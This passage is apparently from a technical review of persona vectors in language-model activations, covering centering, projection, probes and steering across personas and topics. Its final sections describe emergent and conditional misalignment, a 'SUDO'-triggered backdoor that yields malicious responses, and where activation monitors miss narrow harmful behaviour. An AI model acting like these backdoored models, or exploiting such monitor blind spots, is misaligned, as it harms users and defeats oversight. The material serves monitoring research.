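Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that mean-centering had mixed effects on real activations. The study gave Mistral 7B descriptions of 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 30 to 49, and compared the cosine distances between the resulting activations with the differences between the groups' real answers to Pew surveys. The groups cover six pairs of attributes, such as party and age. The activations had a large shared offset. Their mean was 95 percent as long as the average activation, whereas the mean of vectors pointing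 in random directions would have a length close to zero. The table shows the correlation between the cosine distances and the survey differences at layer 17, before and after subtracting the grand mean.

| Groups compared | Before centering | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| All types pooled | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

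Centering improved the pooled correlation but reduced the correlation within each of the three types Robbani tested. Robbani attributes the pooled gain to a change in the relative scale of distances for different types. Such a change can improve a ranking that mixes the types without improving the ranking within any of them, so Robbani reports only uncentered, within-type results. The prompts contained only descriptions of the groups, without survey questions, so there was no interaction between group and question for centering to hide.

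Similar confusion arose earlier in brain imaging. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated responses to faces and houses in two halves of an experiment. They set the correlation between the two face patterns to 0.7 and all the others, including the one between the two house patterns, to 0.3. After they subtracted the mean pattern from each half, the face and house patterns had the same positive correlation across halves, so the houses looked as reliable as the faces. The correlations between faces and houses became negative.

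Centering two conditions on their joint average always makes their patterns exact opposites, so an "evil" and a "kind" persona will have a cosine of −1 however the model represents them. For m centered vectors of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(m − 1), or −0.25 with five personas. A moderately negative cosine in a small set is therefore not evidence that the model represents two personas as opposites.

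Garrido and colleagues recommend leaving the mean in for most analyses. That advice is harder to follow for language models, where a large shared offset pushes all the raw cosine similarities close together. Half of the cosine distances between Robbani's groups were below 0.10. Euclidean distance avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the origin. A study that uses centered cosines should name the personas included in the mean, because adding 50 pirate personas would shift the mean and change the similarity between the ghost and the bard.

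### Centering translated problems and spoken sentences

Two studies of other crossed tables show how much can remain after centering. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems in 11 languages to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and recorded residual-stream activations at the last prompt token. The languages correspond to personas, and the problems to questions. One of the methods they tested uses the same random-effects model, with terms for problem, language, their interaction and residual noise.

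The paper uses two methods to find directions that describe a change of language. MEAN-SVD averages each language's activations over all problems and finds the directions, at most ten, that separate the 11 averages. DIFFPCA, the paper's own method, subtracts each problem's average over languages, scales every remainder to the same length, and runs a principal component analysis on all of them. MEAN-SVD therefore discards nearly all of the interaction between problem and language before finding directions, while DIFFPCA keeps it.

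For each problem, Punglia and colleagues then subtracted the activation in one language from the activation in another and measured how much of the squared length of this difference lay along the directions. If the effects of problem and language simply added together, the difference would be the same for every problem, and the ten MEAN-SVD directions would capture all of it. On new problems from the same collection, at the middle layers where these directions did worst, they captured 42 to 59 percent, depending on the model. Ten DIFFPCA directions captured 48 to 61 percent. In Qwen 2.5, 100 DIFFPCA directions captured 74 percent, compared with 3 percent for 100 random ones.

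The language averages therefore could not account for roughly half of the change due to translation at those layers. This is some of the most direct evidence that averages can miss a large part of a crossed table of activations, although it concerns languages, not personas. Each problem had only one translation per language, so the missing half combines true interaction between problem and language with the quirks of individual translations.

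Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *ParaGeo*, used a speech model to produce eight sentences in 80 requested styles, such as a whisper or a sarcastic tone. They replayed the recordings to the model, averaged its keys and values over the audio, and subtracted each sentence's average across styles. They show algebraically that this exactly removes any additive sentence effect, meaning a vector added equally to all the activations for one sentence. This holds even when some recordings are missing. But only 590 of the 640 recordings were usable, so the averages for different sentences cover slightly different styles. Interactions between sentence and style remain whether or not recordings are missing.

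Their results suggest that a lot does remain. After centering, the same style in two different sentences had an average cosine similarity of only 0.152. If the centered activations have similar lengths, this similarity is roughly

σ²(style) / [σ²(style) + σ²(interaction) + σ²(noise)].

On that reading, the consistent effect of style accounts for about 15 percent of the centered variance. The rest is interaction and noise, which can't be separated with only one recording per cell.

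This kind of centering has a practical limit. To center a new sentence, Liu and colleagues needed recordings of it in many other styles. Likewise, a researcher can center a persona's answer to a new question only after collecting other personas' answers to it. A system that monitors live conversations would normally have just one answer to each question, so it couldn't center that answer this way.

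### Removing directions instead of averages

Centering shifts activations by a fixed vector, whereas *iterative nullspace projection* deletes entire directions. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, applied it to six personas, including assistants that use emoji, write only in capitals or refuse to answer. They gave two models 350 mathematics problems, once with a neutral system prompt and once with the persona. A linear classifier then learned to tell the two sets of activations apart. They removed the component of every activation along the classifier's weight vector w,

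x → x − (w·x / |w|²) w,

and repeated the process until a new classifier did no better than chance. At layer 20, this took 18 to 23 rounds in Llama 3 8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A persona effect that lies along one direction and has no interaction can still take many rounds to remove. Suppose a persona shifts every activation by the same vector α. The classifier's w will usually not be parallel to α, because it also has to avoid directions in which the problems differ. Removing w then leaves part of α for the next round. Needing 20 or 30 rounds therefore doesn't show that a persona has 20 or 30 separate aspects.

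Subtracting each persona's mean is the kind of centering closest to projection. It makes the averages with and without the persona equal in one step, so a linear classifier has no signal for detecting the persona in those data. Centering keeps the question effects intact, while projection also deletes whatever part of them lies along the removed directions. Unlike projection, though, centering requires knowing which persona produced an activation.

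Both methods can leave information about the persona in the activations. After Malik and ElSherief removed all the directions from Llama's activations, linear classifiers identified the persona with 49 to 55 percent accuracy, where chance is 50. Nonlinear classifiers still reached 63 to 79 percent. An interaction between persona and prompt could produce this pattern. If a persona raises the projection on some direction by 1 unit for algebra problems and lowers it by 1 unit for geometry problems, the average shift can be zero. A linear classifier then finds no difference, but a nonlinear one can detect the persona by combining the projection with the subject of the problem. Malik and ElSherief did not test this explanation. They also averaged the activations over the whole input, including the words of the persona instruction, which may account for some of what the nonlinear classifiers detected.

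## Whether persona directions hold on new questions

Researchers use persona directions to read activations and to steer models, and they usually want a direction to work on questions other than those used to find it. A *linear probe* reads an activation x by computing w·x + b, with the direction w and the constant b trained to predict a property such as whether a response is deceptive. Steering replaces x with x + λs, where s is the steering vector and λ is its strength. When a probe or steering vector works on one set of questions and fails on another, persona-by-question interaction is one possible cause.

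### Why a direction can fail

Suppose a ghost and an analyst answer the same question j. Leaving noise aside, the gap between their projections on a direction d is

d·(α_ghost − α_analyst) + d·(γ_ghost,j − γ_analyst,j).

The first term is the same for every question, so only interaction can shrink or reverse the gap.

A probe with a fixed threshold can fail even when persona and question don't interact. Suppose the ghost scores 2 and the analyst −2 on office etiquette, so a threshold of 0 separates them. On questions about death, the main effect of the question adds 5 to both scores, making them 7 and 3. The gap is still 4, but the probe now classifies both as the ghost. Probes are often measured by *AUROC*, the probability that a random example of the target class scores higher than a random example of the other class, so 0.5 is chance. Here AUROC would be 1 within each topic, although the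 probe's accuracy on death is 50 percent.

Noise is another possible cause, since a direction computed from few responses is partly random. A confounded training set can also cause the problem. If all the deceptive examples concern money and all the honest ones concern cooking, the probe may learn to detect the topic rather than deception.

Finally, the format may have changed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones in plain text, then tested it on similar statements inside a chat template. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance at layers 24 to 30.

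### Directions from different prompts, domains and languages

A direction can be almost the same for every question and still depend heavily on the prompt. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. The study didn't include personas, but its crossed design would also work for them. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, then put the same tasks in each. Pairing every evaluation framing with every ordinary-use framing gives 36 directions, each the difference between the mean activations for the two framings.

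In ten models with up to 7 billion parameters, directions computed from the same pair of framings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.375. The activations were averaged over the whole prompt, so the framing's repeated words could have inflated the first figure. But using only the last token gave similar results, 0.984 and 0.352.

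About 27 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings, 40 percent was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32 percent was specific to the ordinary-use framing. These shares account for the average similarity of 0.375, which includes pairs of directions with one framing in common. Two directions with no framing in common should have a similarity of only about 0.27.

The choice of framings could reverse the apparent relationship between model size and the probe's score. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the pair of framings, and it was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs. Differences between models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in scores. With one pair of framings, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it to only 0.021,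 and unlimited framings to 0.541. Four models are too few for precise estimates, but Noël found the same pattern in two other model families.

A persona vector built from a single system prompt could have the same weakness, and testing it on new questions would not reveal this.

In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tested whether occupational roles carry over to new subjects. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B six roles, including a cashier, an athlete and a professor of corporate law. The models answered the same 90 questions in every role, 15 from that role's domain and 75 from the others'. They subtracted the default model's activation on each question, which removes the question's effect, and kept responses that a judge scored at least 2 out of 3 for playing the role. They then built one vector from the in-domain questions and another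 from the rest.

| Average cosine similarity of in-domain and out-of-domain vectors | Same role | Different roles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The same-role figures overstate how well each role carries over, because all six vectors share a large component. If the similarity between different roles measures that component, the agreement in what remains is about (0.79 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.37) = 0.67 for Qwen and (0.77 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55) = 0.49 for Llama. These values fall below 1 because of both noise and interaction between role and domain. Sampling noise is probably the smaller part, since repeated extractions of a role's full vector had average similarities above 0.9, although each in-domain vector is based on at most 15 questions.

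Matching each in-domain vector to the nearest average out-of-domain vector nearly always identified the correct role, as did matching each out-of-domain vector to the nearest average in-domain vector. The exception was Llama's cashier, whose out-of-domain vectors matched the cashier role in as few as 10 percent of extractions, a failure that averaging over roles would hide.

Changing the language changes the words of both the system prompt and the question. Yoo and colleagues compared the Assistant Axes in 30 other languages with the English axis and found cosine similarities from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The average was 0.846 for languages with plentiful text on the web, 0.777 for a middle group and 0.577 for those with little. Noise explains only a small part of the difference from English. The similarity between two Swahili runs was 0.886, and between the English runs mentioned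 earlier it was 0.969, so correcting for noise raises the Swahili figure from 0.378 to only 0.378/√(0.886 × 0.969) = 0.41.

The axis was also shorter in languages with a smaller share of web pages (the correlation was 0.904), meaning that the default Assistant and the role-playing personas lay closer together in those languages. The two effects multiply when someone uses an English probe in another language. If a language's axis were half as long as the English one and had a similarity of 0.4 with it, the probe would measure a gap 20 percent as large as in English.

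Chinese is an exception, with the longest axis of all 31 languages but a similarity of only 0.62 with English. A judge kept 38 percent of role-playing responses in languages with little text, compared with 82 percent in the top group, but the trends persisted when Yoo and colleagues used every response. Nobody checked the machine translations by hand, so poorer translation could explain some of the difference.

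### Probes on new datasets, personas and topics

Mahadik and Skapars provide evidence that persona vectors can help probes transfer. They tested five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets on Llama 3.2 3B, training a probe on each and testing it on the others. They compared probes that used the full activations with probes that used only three numbers, the activation's coordinates along the leading principal components of their persona vectors. The three-number probes did better for most pairs of different datasets, but sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset.

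The full probes may be learning dataset-specific details, which would explain this pattern. The training sets had only 84 to 599 examples, far fewer than the number of coordinates in an activation, so a full probe can fit them in many ways. A probe with three inputs can't use most of those details, even when they would help on familiar data.

The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them. Persona coordinates improved transfer between the groups. The groups could reflect two kinds of sycophancy or a difference in format, since three of the five datasets came from the same benchmark. The smallest test set had 22 examples, which gives an AUROC of 0.7 a standard error of about 0.11, so individual comparisons are unreliable.

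In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe transfers to new personas and to new topics. They repeatedly had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, and used the choices to estimate how much the model preferred each of 6,000 tasks. They trained the probe to predict these preferences from the activation at the end of the user's message.

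The probe worked well on new topics, though less well than on familiar ones. On new tasks from familiar topics, its predictions had a correlation with preferences of 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers trained it on 13 topics and tested it on a fourteenth, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. The share of variance predicted, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 75 to 70 percent for Gemma and from 89 to 76 percent for Qwen.

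The probe also carried over to personas it had not been trained on. Gilg and colleagues trained it on the default Assistant and applied it to Gemma's activations under six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a probe that only reproduced the Assistant's preferences would have scored about −0.146. The trained probe scored 0.243. When they trained a separate probe on each of the seven personas, all 42 transfers from one persona to another beat the corresponding baseline.

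This transfer requires an interaction between persona and question. For persona i, the probe's score on task j is a constant plus w·βⱼ + w·γᵢⱼ. The question effect w·βⱼ is the same for every persona, so the probe can rank tasks differently for the evil character and the Assistant only if the interaction term w·γᵢⱼ differs between them. A direction that holds across personas is therefore not evidence that interactions are absent.

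This interaction can be large. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma 500 pairs of harmful and benign requests with prepared responses that fulfilled them, and read the probe at the end of each response. The harmful version scored 4.52 lower than the benign one under the Assistant and 1.15 higher under the evil character. In this two-by-two comparison, the interaction's sum of squares is about 2.8 times that of harmfulness's main effect. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model still scored the harmful version 1.01 lower under the evil character, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal appeared only in Gemma at the end of the response; in Qwen, or at the end of the user's message, the gap shrank without changing sign.

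The transfer is also far from complete. Among pairs of non-Assistant personas, the predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona being tested and at 0.67 with those of the persona used for training. This would happen if the question effect along w were larger than the interaction. With the total number of tasks held fixed, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71. There was almost no transfer between Qwen's default Assistant and a version fine-tuned into a sadist, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

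Gilg and colleagues then removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The later probes did almost as well as the first on new tasks from familiar topics, but performance on held-out topics collapsed after the first removal. The later directions therefore carry topic-specific information. If a model likes fiction and dislikes harmful requests, for example, a probe can predict many of its preferences by recognizing the topic, and many directions may identify topics. Recognizing topics doesn't help the probe predict preferences on a topic missing from its training data.

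The second direction nevertheless predicted the preferences of 20 other personas almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. Testing only on new personas would therefore not have revealed its failure on new topics.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a truth probe trained on an ordinary model still works after fine-tuning turns the model into a character. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into each of 30 characters and retrained the probe on each version. They scored 14,400 statements with every combination of model and probe. The table shows the average scores, in log odds.

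| | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| **Model fine-tuned into a character** | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Fine-tuning lowers the score by 0.320 on average, and retraining the probe lowers it by 0.395. The effect of fine-tuning differs between the two probes by 0.062. This interaction is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but it is only about a fifth the size of either main effect and accounts for 0.4 percent of the variation among the four averages, measured in sums of squares. The two probes also point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. However, these scores come from layer 30, where the original probe performed at chance in the chat format, so they are stronger evidence that the probe's direction is stable than that the probe measures truth there.

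This interaction is between model and probe. An interaction between persona and question was easier to see when Sturgeon and colleagues compared types of statement. They gave the original model system prompts for 15 historical characters and compared false claims that the character would have believed with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. At layer 56, the change in truth score was 0.86 higher for the claims the character would have believed, and the difference was positive for all 15 characters. The averages in the table can't show this difference because they combine every kind of statement.

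### Steering individual questions

A steering vector can move a model toward a behavior on average but away from it on many individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions. One answer to each question matched a target behavior, such as accepting changes to the model's goals. For each dataset, they computed a steering vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They repeated this with seven ways of prompting the model, for instance with or without an instruction and worked examples.

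Steering raised the average log odds of the matching answer for every prompt type, but it lowered the log odds on 29 to 43 percent of the test questions, depending on the prompt type. The share of questions with lowered log odds ranged from 3 percent in some datasets to 50 percent in others. A vector unrelated to the behavior would typically lower them on 50 percent of questions. If the effects are normally distributed and one-third are negative, the average effect is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero.

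These failures occurred even though the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. More training questions would not have helped much, because vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 questions already had cosine similarities above 0.99. As with the generalizability coefficient, an average can be stable even when the effects on single questions differ greatly.

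Braun and colleagues found a useful warning sign in the training data. For each question, they took the difference δⱼ between the activations for the two answers and computed its cosine similarity with the steering vector s:

agreementⱼ = δⱼ·s / (|δⱼ||s|).

Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals in datasets with higher average agreement. It also worked better where the activations for the two answers overlapped less along s. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports the same two predictors for the same model and datasets. Braun attributes the unreliability to behaviors that no single direction represents well. Neither study tests whether the predictors work in other models.

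Low agreement can come from noise as well as interaction, and only replicates can separate the two. In the earlier example, the persona variance was 5, the interaction variance was 20 and the noise variance was 25. A persona's effect on one question would then have a typical cosine similarity of √(5/50) = 0.32 with its true average effect. Without noise, the similarity would be √(5/25) = 0.45.

Steering works only if the output responds to the direction, which agreement among activations does not guarantee. For small λ, the effect on question j is roughly λ s·gⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of the log odds with respect to the activation on that question. Steering backfires when s·gⱼ is negative, even if δⱼ points the same way as s. Xu's substitution test also depends on distinguishing the size of a change from the output's sensitivity to it.

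The role vectors of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues were about as reproducible in Llama as in Qwen, but they had a weaker effect in Llama. In Qwen, adding the vector raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role from 9.3 to 32.0 percent, while a random vector of the same size had no clear effect. In Llama, the gain was 7 points when the model always chose its most probable next token, and it was not distinguishable from zero when the model sampled its answers. A vector for French, built in the same way, made Qwen answer in French but did not make Llama do so, so the weaker effect in Llama was not specific to roles.

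Gilg and colleagues found a similar contrast. In Gemma, they added the Assistant's preference vector to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. Going from strong negative to strong positive steering raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 5 to 95 percent, averaged over the six non-Assistant personas. In a small pilot with Qwen, steering changed the choice by only 6 percentage points, although the probe predicted preferences better in Qwen than in Gemma.

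Steering can also succeed with vectors that point in different directions. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the seven prompt types gave vectors with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects were similar. Low similarity between two vectors is a reason to test both on new questions, but it doesn't prove that either will fail.

### Testing on held-out topics and personas

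A good validation design leaves out entire topics and entire personas, then measures performance in four situations:

| | New questions on familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar personas** | Reference score | Adds the effect of a change of topic |
| **New personas** | Adds the effect of a change of persona | Combines both changes |

A random split of the questions gives only the reference score, because every topic appears in both the training and test data. The drop from left to right in the first row is the most direct sign that a direction depends on topic. The bottom-right cell is usually closest to real use, because a deployed model may take on an unfamiliar character while discussing an unfamiliar subject.

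1. **Label the topics and group the personas before training.** Similar personas, such as a villain and a sadist, should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the supposedly new persona is nearly a copy of a familiar one. All topics should use the same question format.
2. **Cross the training data.** Every training persona should answer every training question, with several wordings of each system prompt. Holding out one wording shows whether the direction depends on the phrasing.
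3. **Make all the choices on the training topics.** These include the layer, the token position, the probe's threshold and the steering strength. The score that Noël examined takes the best result over all layers, which rewards luck. When Noël randomly reversed the labels used to build published directions for four models, the resulting meaningless directions typically scored 70 to 116 percent as high as the originals.
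4. **Compare the probe with one that sees only the text.** In Noël's test set, the evaluation examples were multiple-choice questions and the others were ordinary user requests. A classifier using only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. A high score on such a set says little about what the activations represent.
5. **Measure the drop fairly.** The within-topic and cross-topic probes should train on equal numbers of questions, because leaving out a topic also leaves less data. Repeating the extraction with new responses shows how much of the drop noise could cause.
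6. **Report each topic and question separately.** For a persona vector, this means computing the agreement between the vector and the persona's effect on each held-out question. For steering, it means reporting the share of questions that move the wrong way.

The sixth step matters because a score pooled over topics can be misleading. Gilg and colleagues combined the predictions for all 14 held-out topics before computing the correlation. A probe could do fairly well on that measure by predicting that the model prefers fiction to harmful requests, without predicting which stories the model prefers. Correlations within each held-out topic would test whether the probe predicts preferences within a topic, and the difference between topic averages could be reported alongside them.

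Having only 14 topics also limits the precision of the result, because they provide just 14 observations of how a probe handles a new topic. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole topics, and whole personas too if the claim extends to new personas.

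## Whether averaged persona vectors hide safety-relevant interactions

A developer can watch for harmful behavior by projecting each response's activations onto a persona vector and raising an alarm when the projection passes a threshold. If a persona is harmful on only one topic, a vector averaged over many topics might not reveal it. The argument that averaged vectors hide such cases has four premises:

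1. Averaging over questions discards the interaction between persona and question.
2. Activations contain interactions between persona and topic.
3. Some of these interactions accompany harmful behavior that is confined to a topic.
4. Monitors built from averaged vectors miss these interactions.

The first two hold up well. The third rests mostly on model outputs, and the fourth is true only in some circumstances.

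### What averaging discards

Suppose that, along one direction, a persona shifts a model's activations by 10 units on 5 of 100 questions and by 0 on the other 95. The average shift is 0.5. The mean squared shift is 5 × 10²/100 = 5, and the average shift accounts for only 0.5² = 0.25 of that, or 5 percent. The other 95 percent comes from the interaction, the difference between each question's shift and the average, which is 9.5 on the five questions and −0.5 on the rest. If a persona has the same shift on a fraction p of the questions and none elsewhere, the interaction's share is 1 − p, regardless of the shift's size.

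In a complete table, the interactions sum to zero for each persona, so averaging over the questions removes them. A persona that shifted the activations by 0.5 on all 100 questions would therefore have the same persona vector as one whose shifts varied by question but averaged 0.5.

Averaging may discard information that helps predict behavior. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu and colleagues tested whether personas with similar averaged vectors also behave alike. For each persona, they picked one from the 5 percent that behaved most similarly and one from the 20 percent that behaved least similarly. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary distance between the averaged vectors identified the similar one 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A distance that follows the curved shape of the data raised this to 68.2 percent. Their measure of behavior compares two personas question by question,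 so it includes differences that cancel in an average. Those differences could explain some of the errors, but so could noise or reading only the last token of each response.

One objection is that a monitor usually scales the persona vector to length 1, so only its direction matters. In the example with 100 questions, the average is a twentieth of the size of the real shift but points in the same direction. Projecting one of the five unusual responses onto the scaled vector gives 10.

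Noise weakens this objection. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in each of 4,096 coordinates, the average over all 100 questions contains a shift of 0.5 and noise with a length of about 12.8, so its cosine similarity with the true direction is about 0.04. An average over only the five relevant questions contains a shift of 10 and noise with a length of about 57, so its similarity is about 0.17. Including the other 95 questions therefore makes the estimated direction less accurate. If all 100 questions produced the shift, the similarity would be 0.62.

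The questions may also leave out the relevant topic. The usual persona vector pipeline uses 20 questions. If 5 percent of all possible questions produce the shift, a random set of 20 has a 36 percent chance of containing none of them. For 240 random questions, the chance is about 5 in a million. But researchers write their questions to bring out particular traits, so even a long list can omit a narrow topic.

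### Topic-dependent persona effects in activations

*Beyond Static Personas* looked for neurons whose response to a personality instruction depends on the topic. It gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B opposite instructions, such as "be extraverted" and "be introverted", and asked them questions on 30 topics. For each neuron and topic, it calculated the share of response tokens on which the neuron was active under each instruction. If the two shares differed by more than 10 percentage points, the neuron counted as a persona neuron for that topic. The number of these neurons in each layer varied by topic.

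Comparing two instructions on the same topic removes any effect the topic has under both, so a difference that changes between topics is an interaction. But the cutoff exaggerates such changes, because a neuron with a difference of 11 points on one topic and 9 on another counts as a persona neuron only for the first. Some of the variation could also be noise, which one could estimate by splitting a topic's questions in half and identifying the neurons separately in each half.

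The study's comparison of distances between topics and between personalities is weaker evidence, because those distances include shifts that all personalities share.

The study also introduced IRIS, a steering method that strengthens the persona neurons of the topics most similar to the current question. On two tests that score trait expression out of 10, IRIS averaged 9.59 and 9.26 with Llama, compared with 9.43 and 9.09 for a method that uses one set of neurons for all topics. The gain is small, though scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement. Topic matching may also explain little of the gain, because IRIS often failed to identify the topic. Its top two topics included the one assigned by a separate text classifier in 6 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the trait and the test, compared with about 7 percent by chance.

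*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. Qwen 2.5 14B first wrote responses under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then fed the same responses back to the model under two other system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The question and response were the same in both cases, so the difference in activations could come only from the description of the speaker.

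For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf found the four directions that captured most of these differences. If the effects of persona and subject simply added together, all four subjects would have the same directions, apart from noise. Their average overlap was 0.513, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space. Random sets would overlap by about 0.0008. A large part of the reckless persona's effect is therefore common to all four subjects, and another part depends on the subject.

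Noise also lowers the overlap, but directions for writing style, which Nadaf estimated from the same number of contrasting prompts, had an overlap of 0.801. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, unless persona differences are much weaker than stylistic ones. Gilg and colleagues' evil character responded to harmful requests in the opposite way to the Assistant, which is further evidence that persona and question interact in activations.

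### Harmful behavior on one kind of question

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Mixing harmless examples into the training data seems to prevent it, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the model can still behave badly on questions that resemble the harmful examples.

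They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that were all safe except the fish and seafood recipes, each of which contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked eight questions unrelated to recipes, each in a generic version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and collected 100 answers to each. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to three of the questions from a version of GPT-4o trained on data in which 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous.

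| Question | Generic version | Maritime version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

With 100 answers, a true rate of up to 3 percent could still produce no misaligned answers, so the dinner party result is weak evidence on its own. The eight generic questions together are more informative, because zero misaligned answers out of about 800 means the average rate is probably below 0.4 percent. The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to generic questions even when only 10 percent of the recipes were poisonous.

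In another experiment, the harmful data were insecure code, and the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Without the cue, GPT-4o's average rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent in every mixture with up to 90 percent insecure code. With the cue, the rate was 22.3 percent for a mixture with 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent for one with 90 percent.

Not every question showed this gradual rise. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, more insecure code sometimes led to fewer misaligned answers. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three key mixtures, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap. An average over questions can therefore hide opposite trends.

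These results show how fine-tuned models behave, but they don't separate prompt effects from persona effects in the models' activations. The models also weren't playing characters from a system prompt, although Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the training creates "conditional personas".

Even the behavior might not involve an interaction if it is measured in log odds. Suppose fine-tuning adds 3.65 to the log odds of a misaligned answer on every question. If the log odds were originally −12 on a generic question and −6 on its maritime version, the rate of misaligned answers would rise from 0.0006 to 0.02 percent on the generic question and from 0.25 to 8.7 percent on the maritime one. A test with 100 answers per question would probably find no misaligned answers to the generic question, even after fine-tuning. It isn't clear why a question about a fishing trip would start so much closer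 to a misaligned answer, but the table alone doesn't rule this out.

A crossover interaction would exclude it, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a related experiment. The researchers trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on advice that is appropriate in its own context but harmful in another. One training set covered animal breeding, where selection by sex is normal, and its test was about equality between men and women. Another encouraged sharing research data and open-source code, and its test was about users' private data. The third described dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and its test was about people's physical safety.

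The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen3 8B.

| Test | Before training | Trained on breeding | Trained on data sharing | Trained on dangerous acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 1.6 | 29.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| Physical safety | 6.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 17.0 |
| General test for emergent misalignment | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The model trained on breeding did worse than the model trained on data sharing on the gender equality test, but better on the privacy test. Across the nine rates for the three trained models and three specific tests, the interaction between model and test accounts for 91 percent of the sum of squares, and the main effects account for the rest. That share applies only to these pairings, which the researchers chose because they expected each training set to affect its own test.

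Bakman and colleagues also found that, before fine-tuning, the test questions already had activations similar to those of the corresponding training questions. Fine-tuning shifted both sets in similar ways, and moving a question's activation along this shift activated a direction they had linked to the misaligned behavior. This connects harm on a particular subject with a change in activations on that subject. But they compared versions of a model, so it is not yet known whether prompted characters produce similar patterns.

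### When a monitor misses an interaction

Although a persona vector is an average, a monitor applies it to one response at a time. With v as the persona vector scaled to length 1, the projection of a response is

v·hᵢⱼᵣ = v·μ + v·αᵢ + v·βⱼ + v·γᵢⱼ + v·eᵢⱼᵣ.

Averaging cancels the interaction γᵢⱼ in the persona vector v, but the interaction is still present in the response, so a monitor can detect it if it lies along v and is large enough.

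In the example with 100 questions, suppose the projections of ordinary responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A monitor with a threshold of 4.65 would flag 1 percent of them. On the five questions where the persona shifts activations by 10, the monitor would flag 99.6 percent of the persona's responses, even though the average shift across all 100 questions is only 0.5.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on 500 malicious responses to prompts that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and on 500 harmless responses to the same prompts without the trigger. They then projected the model's responses onto an "evil" vector from the usual averaging pipeline. Both the projections and a judge's ratings of evil behavior stayed near their baseline without the trigger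 and rose sharply with it. A test limited to ordinary prompts would have missed the change, but it was visible in projections onto the averaged vector when the trigger was present.

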